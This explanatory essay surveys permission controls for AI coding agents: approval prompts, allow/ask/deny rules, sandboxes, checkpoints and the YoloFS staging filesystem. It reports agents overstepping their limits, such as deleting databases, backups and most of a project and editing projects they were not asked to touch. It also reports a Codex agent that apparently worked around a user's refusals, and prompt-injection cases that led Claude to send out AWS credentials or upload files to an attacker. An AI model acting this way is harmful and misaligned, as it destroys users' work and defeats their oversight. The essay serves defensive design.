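
Unlike Anthropic's testers, programmers who use agents at work have something to lose, but the evidence about them is mostly self-reported. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third of these respondents also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee found reading and approving every request exhausting, and another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool that should save time.

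Since nobody can study every request closely, practitioners use shortcuts. They look first at the kind of action. Nearly all (98%) are more willing to grant read-only access, and 77% check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. They also ask whether the request fits the task, and 67% are less likely to grant one that doesn't. They are more comfortable granting access with a clear boundary, such as a single folder. About 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data in any context, and 56% would never let it use `sudo`, the command that runs another command with an administrator's powers. Only 23% would never allow a deletion, presumably because deleting files is a normal part of programming.

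These rules are sensible, but they rely on what the prompt displays. A user who watches for the word `delete` will not find it in `python3 setup.py`, even if the script deletes files. A user who trusts read-only access may let an agent read a key, and a later command may then send that key elsewhere. Checking whether a request fits the task can also miss overreach. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

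In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent produced, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people read prompts, although heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Reviewing the code can't make up for careless approvals, because a deleted folder or a leaked key may not appear in the finished code.

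Approving commands is only one way to supervise an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who start supervising when they configure the agent and plan the task, and later check its work. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often an agent checks in, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. This fits the high rejection rate for plans, which agents present at such a milestone. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often.

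So a user who approves everything may still be supervising in other ways, such as by interrupting the agent. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose database and backups were deleted in nine seconds.

### Showing what can be undone, and refusing an approach

Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action, and how. The practitioners they interviewed already consider reversibility. One is wary of deletion requests but keeps backups and uses Git so that mistakes are recoverable. Deleting a file that Git can restore deserves less attention than an irreversible change to the system, yet a prompt that shows only the command presents both the same way. If products reserved stronger warnings and extra confirmations for actions that are hard to reverse, users would have a reason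 to take those prompts seriously.

A harness often can't determine whether a shell command is reversible, and a wrong label could be worse than none. For example, Cowork deleted 110 legal documents that it had just copied. A harness might well have labeled the deletion recoverable because of those copies, but they were empty. Such labels would be much more reliable for built-in tools that save a copy before each edit.

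Their other recommendation concerns refusals. One interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the user felt that it had found a way around the refusals. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the user couldn't tell and had no way to say which alternatives were acceptable.

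A refusal blocks only one tool call, and often the user wants the agent to find another way. For example, a user who refuses to let the agent install one library is usually happy for it to use another. But a user who refuses access to a password file may mean that the agent should not do anything that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues want products to let users say which they mean.

Some products, including Devin when it presents a plan, let users attach a comment to their decision. When the approver in *Shall We Approve?* blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer alternative and not to repeat the operation in an equivalent form. Both the comment and the instruction are text for the model to read, so they are preferences rather than controls. If the model tries the same thing in a different form, the user may have to recognise it in a new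 prompt, or may get no prompt because a standing rule already allows the new command.

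## Standing rules that allow, ask or deny

A standing rule lets the user answer a permission question once, in advance. Users can write rules in a settings file or create them from an approval prompt. When the agent wants to run a project's tests, Anthropic's Claude Code offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Choosing it saves a rule that applies in every later session in that repository, the folder where Git keeps the project. But an approval to edit files expires when the session ends.

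### How a harness matches a command

In Claude Code, a rule for shell commands consists of the tool's name, `Bash`, and a pattern in parentheses. `Bash(npm test)` matches only that exact command. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. `Bash(git log *)` matches every command that begins with `git log`, which lists a project's past versions, whereas `Bash(git *)` matches every Git command, including those that upload or discard work. A space before the asterisk also changes what the rule matches. `Bash(ls *)` covers only `ls`, which lists files, but `Bash(ls*)` also covers a different program called `lsof`.

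Codex matches by prefix, comparing the first few words of a command with the rule. In an example from OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed change on GitHub, matches `gh pr view 7888` but not the same command with an option between `pr` and `view`. A rule can include sample commands that should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the rule. An "allow" rule in Codex removes the prompt and also lets the command run outside the sandbox.

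One line can hold several commands. For example, `npm test && git push` runs the tests and uploads the work if they pass. Claude Code checks the two parts separately. The line runs without a prompt only if both parts are allowed to, and a rule that denies either part blocks the whole line. Codex does the same with simple lines. If a line uses more advanced shell features, Codex treats it as a single command, so a rule allowing one of its parts doesn't apply.

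Some products also come with built-in rules. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found about 150 such rules for shell commands in Claude Code, 120 in Codex, 10 in the open-source OpenCode and none in Cursor.

The rules a product proposes can be much broader than the action the user is asked to approve. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a single file. Codex wrote a short script and offered to stop asking before it ran `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting would also have let Codex use the command on other files later without asking. OpenAI advises users to review a suggested prefix carefully before accepting it.

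### Which rule wins

When several rules match, the strictest one applies. Claude Code looks for a matching deny rule, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and stops at the first it finds, even if another matching rule is more specific. If a user denies `aws *`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud, and allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks `aws s3 ls`. Codex uses the same order, with the labels "forbidden", "prompt" and "allow".

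A user therefore can't write a broad prohibition and then make exceptions to it. To permit one `aws` command and keep control of the others, the user has to allow that command and write no rule for the others, so that the permission mode applies to them.

The order also applies across settings files. A denial in either the project's or the user's settings blocks a command that the other allows. Claude Code has one exception, for add-ons called mods. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a business login, a user-installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

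### Four commands under three rules

Suppose a Claude Code user has three rules, which allow `npm test`, ask about `git push *` and deny `rm -rf *`. The don't-ask permission mode refuses anything that would otherwise cause a prompt. With the sandbox off, four commands would be handled as follows.

| Command | Matching rule | Manual mode | Auto mode | Don't-ask mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Allow | Runs | Runs | Runs |
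| `git push origin main` | Ask | User decides | User decides | Refused |
| `rm -rf build` | Deny | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| `python tidy.py` | None | User decides | Reviewer decides | Refused |

The rules handle the test run and the push much as the user would want, but they handle the deletion less well. A folder named `build` usually holds compiled files that the next build will recreate, so the rule has probably blocked a harmless cleanup.

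The script is the hardest case. No rule matches it. Even if the script deleted a folder the user needs, the rule against `rm -rf` would not apply, because those characters don't appear in the command.

### One test command or a whole interpreter

A user who tires of approving the script could allow `python tidy.py` or `python *`. The second rule in effect allows the agent to do anything the user's account can do. Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it is given, and that code can delete files, send data over the network and start other programs. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command, and found them in the settings of 43% of active terminal users in June 2026.

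A rule that allows only `npm test` can still let an agent run code it wrote, because the agent can edit the tests. Those edits change project files, so they require approval in manual mode and leave a trace that the user can find in Git. A rule that allows all Python commands also covers code that the agent writes directly into the command and never saves.

Tools that run other commands inside a prepared environment need the same care as interpreters. Anthropic gives the example of a rule allowing `devbox run *`, which would also allow `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command that deletes the current folder. It recommends a separate rule for each inner command. OpenAI's *Auto-review* likewise advises users to allow `cargo test` (which runs a Rust project's tests) instead of `python` or `curl` (which transfers data over the network).

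Broad rules matter even more in auto mode because Claude Code applies the user's rules before it consults the automated reviewer. A command that matches an allow rule therefore normally runs without review. If `python *` remained in force, the commands that Anthropic considers most capable of causing damage would never reach the reviewer.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that allow all shell commands, any code in an interpreter, or package managers' run commands, which start scripts that a project defines. It keeps narrow rules such as `npm test` and restores the suspended ones when the user leaves the mode. Anthropic describes the list of suspended rules as a best effort that will inevitably be incomplete. A broad rule for a less common tool may therefore remain active, and the user would have no obvious sign that the reviewer is being skipped.

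In Claude Code, allow rules also cannot approve a few dangerous actions, such as an `rm` command that the harness recognises as deleting the user's home directory or the root of the disk. Anthropic warns that the harness can miss some of these commands.

### The text of a command and its effect

All these rules are limited because the harness compares them with a command's text, not its effect. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in 52 of their 290 reports and conclude that such filters do not reliably prevent harm. Anthropic likewise says that a deny rule in its own product covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary.

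When rules fail to match the commands they were written for, allow lists tend to prompt the user too often, and deny lists tend to let something through. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to allow `curl` only for addresses on GitHub. If the agent puts an option before the address, the rule no longer matches, and in manual mode the user gets an unnecessary prompt. If a deny rule fails to match, the command goes on to the next check, and in a permissive mode there may be nothing else to stop it. Limits enforced by the operating system don't depend on how a command is worded.

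Rules that block too much also cause trouble, because people switch them off. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues argue from such cases that no policy fixed in advance suits work whose needs change with each task.

One alternative is to write rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", and have a model work out which tools they cover. Yan built a prototype that does this from each tool's name, description and list of inputs. In a simulation with 120 tools, many chosen for being ambiguous or risky, a "never" rule had a miss rate of 14% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interventions to 7%.

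The prototype would be little help with a shell. It classifies a tool by what the tool can do in general and doesn't examine individual calls, and a shell can do nearly everything. A rule against deletion would therefore have to apply to every shell command or to none.

### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Even a harness that matched every rule perfectly would protect people only as well as the rules they chose. Yan's experiment also tested this, by having 113 US residents supervise the same 18 actions. Of these, 11 belonged to the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip's budget.

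Yan compared three permission designs. One group approved or refused every action. In another, the model Claude Sonnet 5 had judged the actions beforehand, allowing 8 and passing the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. The last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five of the required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

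| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

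The rules explain part of the result. Participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". An "ask" rule sends the decision back to the user. Across the group there were 245 instances of overreach. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them, the "allow" rules let 15 run, and the "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. Participants approved 133 of these, so 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran had a user's explicit approval.

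The reason these participants approved so often is less clear. It can't be the number of prompts, since the group with automated review saw almost as many and approved far fewer. Selection explains part of the difference, because the "never" rules had already removed actions that the participants who wrote them would probably have refused. But counting those 31 actions as refusals and the 15 automatic runs as approvals still gives an approval rate of 60%, well above the 40% among people who decided on everything. Perhaps participants who had written rules felt that any action that reached them had already passed a check. The study can't test this, and Yan does not claim to know the cause.

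Participants also welcomed some of the "overreach". One of the seven actions was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Among people who decided on every action, 88% approved it, as did all 31 of the rule writers who saw it. Approving such a call is hardly a failure of protection. However, rule writers were also more likely to approve more sensitive actions. When asked whether the agent could read their private messages, 74% of the rule writers who saw that prompt agreed, compared with 35% of the people who decided on every action.

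People did not always stick to the preferences they had stated before the simulation. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" about an action was later prompted about it under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of these cases they approved it. The rule writers still reported a high sense of control, which did not differ reliably from that of the other groups.

Yan's reviewing model only chose which actions to show people, who did all the blocking. Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions itself, so the 14.5-point gap doesn't measure how standing rules compare with that kind of automated reviewer.

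### What this means for developers

Yan's study excluded software workers, and its actions were emails and purchases, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to programmers. Its rules also covered broader categories than a programmer's rules need to. "Spend money", for example, included both a ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had asked for. Neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right for both, so people had good reason to choose "ask". A programmer can write a rule for `npm test` alone, and the same answer will suit nearly every case.

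But broad categories can't be the whole explanation. In the study, every action that touched private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of it without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up, so they must have thought it prudent to decide later. Programmers who write rules at the start of a project don't know what will come up either.

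Developers also gain more from a rule that settles a question when their agent repeats the same action often. In an 18-action day, Yan's participants spent most of the time they saved on prompts writing the rules, and the remaining saving of 13 seconds could easily be due to chance. If an agent ran the same tests forty times a day, one allow rule would very quickly save more time than it took to write.

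This may push developers toward the opposite mistake. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions in Yan's study ran because of an "allow" rule. Developers often write rules to avoid prompts, and an allow rule for an interpreter removes a great many of them, so their rules may fail mainly by permitting too much.

The finding about "ask" probably still applies, because it doesn't depend on the kind of work. An ask rule for `git push` ensures that someone sees the push, but they may still approve a bad one, just as most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

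### Fixed tasks, unattended runs and firm prohibitions

Standing rules work best when the user knows beforehand which commands the job needs. In continuous integration, for example, a server tests every change that programmers upload. Nobody is there to answer prompts, but the job is the same each time, so its owner can list the commands it needs and refuse everything else.

Claude Code's don't-ask mode is meant for such jobs. It runs commands on the allow list, along with built-in read-only commands and file reads inside the project, and refuses any call that would normally need approval. It also refuses actions under an "ask" rule, and the agent can't ask the user questions. If the allow list lacks a command the job needs, the job may fail, but the owner can read the log and add the command. If a deny list lacks a harmful command, that command would run, and the owner might learn of the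 gap only from the damage.

The allow list still has to be narrow. If the owner had allowed `python *`, don't-ask mode would run it just as it runs `npm test`, with no reviewer to catch a harmful script.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's "never" approval setting turns off prompts, but the sandbox still determines what the agent can do. For unattended runs, OpenAI describes combining this setting with a read-only sandbox. Codex also has a granular setting that automatically rejects some kinds of request and asks the user about others.

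Rules also enforce firm prohibitions more reliably than instructions to the agent do. If a user tells Claude Code not to push, the automated reviewer in auto mode will block pushes that it would otherwise allow. But the reviewer has to find that instruction in the conversation each time, and Claude Code may drop the message when it condenses a long session. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model's context lost an instruction this way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee, since deny rules apply even in bypass mode.

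"Guarantee" is a strong word for a rule that Anthropic also says is not a security boundary. The rule outlasts the conversation, and nothing the model outputs can override it, but it can't block every command that would have the forbidden effect. It protects fairly well against an overeager or mistaken agent, which will usually write the command in its ordinary form, but less well against an agent following an attacker's instructions.

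A prohibition also has to cover what its author thinks it covers. If a user puts the deny rule `Read(/secrets/**)` in their personal Claude Code settings, it protects a `secrets` folder in Claude Code's configuration directory and leaves the `secrets` folder in their project readable. Codex's sample commands can catch some similar mistakes in rules for shell commands, if the author includes the right sample.

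The most dependable prohibitions don't rely on matching the text of a command. Denying the whole `Bash` tool in Claude Code removes it from the model's list of tools, so the agent can't run shell commands, but this also stops it from running the tests. For pushes, a team can take the less drastic step of protecting its main branch on the server, which will then reject a forbidden push however the agent writes the command.

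## Sandboxes and undo

A rule against deleting files won't catch `python tidy.py`, but a sandbox can protect the user's files because the operating system enforces it while the script runs. If the script tries to delete a folder outside its writable area, the deletion fails.

### How the operating system confines a command

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every program's requests to open a file or contact a server. When a sandboxed command makes such a request, the kernel checks it against both the user's rights and the limits the harness set when it started the command. Every program the command starts inherits those limits. In the `cargo build` example, they would apply to the compiler, the malicious build script and anything the script launched, even though the harness has no information about the script.

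On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, which comes with the operating system. The harness writes a profile that lists what the command may read, write and connect to. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but large programs such as Chrome still rely on it. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains that Cursor also considered virtual machines, which took too long to start and used too much memory, and containers, which could run only Linux programs.

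On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap to sandbox commands, and Cursor uses Landlock. Codex uses bubblewrap and falls back on Landlock on some systems, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the filesystem, which can leave out some folders and make others read-only. Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. The program can later tighten these limits but can't loosen them.

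With either tool, the harness has to set the limits on file access before the command starts. Zhong and colleagues point out that if a command unexpectedly needs another folder, these tools can't pause it while the user decides. The access fails, and the harness has to run the command again with wider limits.

The sandbox also has to be available. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, and when it can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A setting prevents Claude Code from starting in that case. On macOS, Codex won't run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen limits.

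### Why files and the network both need limits

A gap in a sandbox's file limits can undo its network limits, and vice versa. If the sandbox for `cargo build` limited only which files a command could change, the build script could still read the SSH key and send it to a stranger. If the sandbox limited only the network, the script couldn't send the key, but it could change the shell's configuration, which affects every terminal the user opens afterwards, even outside the sandbox.

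Codex blocks sandboxed commands from the network by default. Claude Code routes their traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each server's name against a list of allowed names. The list starts empty, and Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a name that isn't on it. Anthropic says that in auto mode, the request goes to the automated reviewer instead.

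Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the user's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Because the instructions came from the user, little marked them as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would work in such a case.

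Claude Code's default sandbox would have only partly protected against this. It lets commands read nearly the whole disk, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`, so the first obstacle would have been a prompt to approve the network address. An employee who had just pasted in the instructions might well have approved it. For stronger protection, users have to add those paths to the list that commands can't read.

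### Codex's three levels

OpenAI describes three sandbox levels for Codex. At the read-only level, the agent can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. At the workspace-write level, it can also edit files and run ordinary commands in the workspace, meaning the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`. Full access removes the limits on files and the network. The table applies when Codex may ask for approval at the first two levels and full access comes with prompts turned off, as it does in the product's menu.

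| What the agent tries to do | Read-only | Workspace-write | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Edit a project file or run local tests | User decides | Allowed | Allowed |
| Edit a file outside the workspace | User decides | User decides | Allowed |
| Download a library | User decides | User decides | Allowed |

Some folders stay read-only even inside the workspace, including `.codex`, which can hold the agent's own settings, and `.git`, where Git keeps the project's history.

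If a command needs more access than its level allows, Codex asks for approval to go beyond the sandbox. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Codex first ran each command inside the sandbox and, if it was blocked, asked whether to run it again outside. This made Codex slower, and it averaged 1.8 tool calls on simple file tasks, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code. Users can send many approval requests to an automated reviewer, or turn prompts off and keep Codex within the sandbox's limits.

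Approving a rerun outside the sandbox can give a command much more access than it needs. A user may approve `npm install` so that it can download a library, but the library's installation scripts then also get access to the user's files. According to Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, its agent requests specific extra privileges for a limited time, and the user sees which ones it is requesting and why. The user can therefore allow network access without lifting the limits on files.

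Codex users can also widen the boundary in advance by making a second folder writable or by writing a rule that lets a particular command run outside the sandbox. OpenAI often prefers such a rule to expanding access for everything.

### Claude Code's sandbox and the 84% figure

Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. In its "auto-allow" mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, with a few exceptions, such as deleting the home directory. Its other mode keeps the regular prompts, so it adds protection but saves no time. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the regular permission checks. Users can turn these retries off.

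The sandbox covers only shell commands, so Anthropic considers it insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs and suggests running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in the company's internal use. Anthropic doesn't say how many people or sessions it measured, or what work they did, and its own engineers may not be typical users. It also gives no figures on damage to support the word "safely". Allowing more actions without asking would also reduce prompts, so the 84% alone doesn't show that users were safer.

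Cursor reports a smaller effect. Haugland writes that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, also without explaining how Cursor measured this. The two figures may measure different things, since an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt. The two products may also have asked about different commands before sandboxing.

An independent test by Zhong and colleagues, which gave several agents the same small file tasks, may help explain why the saving varies. In tasks inside the project folder, Codex with its sandbox asked for no approvals, while Claude Code, with its sandbox off by default, averaged 0.8. In tasks outside the project, Codex averaged 0.8 and Claude Code 1.1. The products differ in other ways too, but the results fit the expectation that a sandbox saves many prompts only when the work stays inside its limits.

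The remaining prompts should be more useful than the ones a sandbox removes, because each concerns a command that needs to cross a boundary. But Haugland says Cursor's agents most often ask for internet access, and most such requests are probably ordinary downloads. Users could get into the habit of approving these too. Neither company reports whether people judge the remaining prompts any better.

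### Builds and tests that don't fit

Programming often needs access to files and services outside the project. Package managers write to shared folders, programs read settings from the home directory, and tests may contact other services. Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 of their 290 reports partly to a sandbox that didn't fit the work. Some sandboxes were too strict and blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor. Others were too loose and let the agent do damage inside the sandbox.

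A strict sandbox can interfere with common tools. Anthropic lists Docker, which many teams use to run software in containers, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Jest, a common tool for testing JavaScript, may hang unless the user turns off one of its features. On macOS, GitHub's command-line tool may fail to verify secure connections. Anthropic recommends running Docker and the GitHub tool outside the sandbox, which solves the problem but leaves those commands without the sandbox's protection.

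A system update can also break a sandbox that used to work. In the Cursor forum post *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, a user reports that every sandboxed command failed without output on a new version of macOS. Unsandboxed commands presumably still worked, so turning the sandbox off would have been an easy fix.

Agents don't always understand why a command failed. In Cursor's internal tests, Haugland writes, agents kept trying the same command without requesting more access. Agents recovered much better after Cursor changed the output to name the limit that had caused the failure and, in some cases, to recommend asking for more access. The new output helps the agent choose the right request, but the user still has to answer it.

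Zhong and colleagues conclude that repeated requests to leave the sandbox push users to disable it. Complaints can't show how many users do this, but the incentive is clear. A programmer whose tests fail ten times a day because of the sandbox can stop the failures by changing one setting, and on most days nothing bad will happen. A slightly looser sandbox that stays on may well protect more people than a strict one that users turn off.

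### Harm inside the boundary

A sandbox does little to protect the project's own files, because the agent has to be able to change them. Most of the damage in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected stayed inside the project, so a sandbox would have prevented little of it.

Turning the sandbox on can remove a check on changes to the project's files. In manual mode, Claude Code normally asks before it edits a file. With auto-allow, a shell command can change the same file without a prompt, because the sandbox permits writing there. The user is better protected against damage to the rest of the disk but has less control over changes to the project.

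Secrets inside the sandbox are also at risk. Anthropic warns that commands in Claude Code's sandbox receive the main program's environment variables by default (settings it passes to programs it starts), and that these often include passwords or access keys. Limiting which files a command can read doesn't protect a key stored in those variables.

Permission to contact a server can also cover more than the user intended. Anthropic's Cowork had to reach Anthropic's servers to work. An outsider showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload other files to the attacker's account on those servers. According to Anthropic, the proxy allowed the upload because the address was permitted. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests made with the session's own credentials.

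The agent can also leave something harmful behind. OpenAI advises users to treat changes to scripts and build steps with care, since the user or another program may later run those files outside the sandbox. So reviewing the agent's changes before running them still matters, even if every command stayed within the sandbox's limits.

### Version control and checkpoints

Undo keeps earlier versions of files so that the user can restore them, but it doesn't limit what an agent may do. It is most useful inside the project, where a sandbox protects least.

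Git can restore only committed work, so OpenAI advises Codex users to commit before they start the agent and often afterwards, so they can go back in small steps. When Codex starts, it recommends workspace-write for folders under version control and read-only for others. This makes sense, because users can safely give the agent more freedom where mistakes are easy to reverse.

Git can't restore some of the files that agents damage. It doesn't track files outside the repository, and programmers usually tell it to ignore large files and files that hold passwords. It would probably not have helped the user whose agent erased the other credentials in `.env`. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, `.git`, so a command that deletes the whole project can delete the history too. Codex guards against this by making `.git` read-only, but the agent then can't commit its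 work without leaving the sandbox.

Claude Code saves a checkpoint of the files it tracks before each request from the user. The user can type `/rewind`, pick an earlier request and restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

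Each checkpoint covers one user request rather than one agent action, so if the agent makes forty good edits and one bad one for the same request, rewinding removes all of them. Rewinding also skips files that are links to other files, and it usually doesn't restore edits by subagents, the helper agents Claude can give part of a task to. Anthropic adds that checkpoints don't undo the creation, moving or deletion of folders.

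The most serious gap in checkpoints is that they don't track changes made by shell commands. Auto-allow makes this gap riskier, because Claude Code can then make those changes without a prompt and can't rewind them. A user who turns on auto-allow should therefore commit to Git first and keep a separate backup of whatever Git ignores.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between an agent's commands and the real files. It holds back every change the agent makes to the disk, rather than copying selected files. They call its three parts staging, snapshots and progressive permission.

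Staging keeps the original files intact. When a command opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and makes the changes there. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent but leaves the original on the disk. The agent sees the disk as if its changes had been applied, so later commands can build on them. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user, but not the agent, can then apply the changes to the disk or discard them.

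Snapshots let the agent undo one command without losing its earlier work. By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent notices damage, it can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes so that the user can review them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

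OverlayFS, a standard part of Linux, can also hold changes back, but it can't efficiently undo single commands because each saved state needs another layer, and creating files gets slower as layers pile up. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots. YoloFS avoids this by keeping the history in a separate log and using only the current state to answer requests. It handled hundreds of snapshots without slowing down ordinary file operations.

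Progressive permission deals with accesses that the user can't undo, such as reading a secret. Each folder can have one of five policies:

- "Allow" permits reading and writing.
- "Read-only" permits reading and refuses changes.
- "Write-ask" permits reading and asks the user before a change.
- "Ask" puts any access to the user.
- "Deny" refuses every access.

A file follows the policy of the nearest folder above it that has one, unless the user sets a policy for the file itself. When a command needs the user's permission to access a file, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the file's path, the program's name and whether the request is to read or write. The user can answer for that request only or save the answer as a rule. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

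In the `cargo build` example, the build would start without a prompt. When the malicious script tried to read the SSH key, YoloFS would pause it and ask the user about `~/.ssh/id_rsa`. Most programmers would find this much easier to judge than `cargo build`. If the user refused, the key would stay private. Any changes the script made would be in the separate store. The agent could see them, return to the previous snapshot and choose a different library.

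### How YoloFS did in tests

Zhong and colleagues first tested whether agents would notice damage from commands that looked harmless. They prepared 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines, each with an ordinary job, such as running a code checker or cleaning up build files, that also did hidden damage. In some projects the agent could read the script responsible, while in others the script was several steps away or the program had no readable source code.

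Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it examined the program and asked the user before running it. Codex asked the user in all 11 because its sandbox blocked the commands, but its prompts showed only the command, not the hidden damage, so Zhong and colleagues didn't count this as success.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks without being told to look for destructive changes. In one task, a code checker deleted two files, which the agent found unusual for such a tool, so it went back to the previous snapshot. The agent reversed the damage in two of the three tasks with no readable source code, and in two of the three with a single readable script. This suggests that seeing a command's effects helped even when the agent couldn't inspect its code, though the numbers are tiny.

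In the other 3 tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, an installer replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file, and a repair program reset configuration files. The agent accepted the changes in all three. YoloFS had not applied the changes to the real files, so the user could still reject them.

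No people took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether a user would reject the staged changes. The changes that fooled the agent may also fool a person looking over a list at the end of the day. In a separate speed test based on building the Linux kernel, YoloFS had to apply more than 100,000 changed files to the disk, which is more than anyone would read through. Staging gives the user a chance to prevent the damage, but the claim that it prevented harm in all 11 tasks assumes that the user spots the harmful changes and rejects them.

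Zhong and colleagues then ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. An automated driver approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Average requests to the user | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

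YoloFS cut Claude Code's permission requests by more than half without reducing its success rate. It didn't produce fewer requests than Codex, which already had a sandbox with a writable project folder. Any advantage over Codex would have to come from better requests and the ability to undo changes, and this test measured neither.

The count also leaves out the review at the end, because it includes only requests that the agent needs answered before it can continue. If each of these tiny tasks ended with a review, the average for YoloFS would be 1.4, higher than for Claude Code alone. In a long session, one review could replace hundreds of prompts, so the saving might be much larger than in the test. The saving depends on how long the review takes, which Zhong and colleagues didn't measure.

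YoloFS is a research system that its own designers tested, and it works only on Linux. But the basic result is believable, because the agent only has to recognise damage afterwards from a list of changed files, which is often easier than predicting what a command will do.

### What undo cannot reach

Restoring a file doesn't make a leaked secret private again. An owner can replace a leaked key, but not a customer's medical records or an unreleased product plan. YoloFS therefore prompts for permission before a command reads a protected file, even though it lets most changes go ahead. Another solution is to keep the secret away from the agent. OpenAI says Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during project setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

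Sent messages are similar. An agent can delete its own copy of an email, but the recipient still has theirs. If the user has the agent write a draft instead, the user can change it until it is sent.

On a remote system, undo depends on what that system offers. A rollback restored the data of Replit's customer, while PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. A copy of the files on the user's laptop would not have helped in either case. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and online services could follow the same principles as YoloFS, by showing an agent's changes, making them reversible where possible and checking irreversible actions beforehand.

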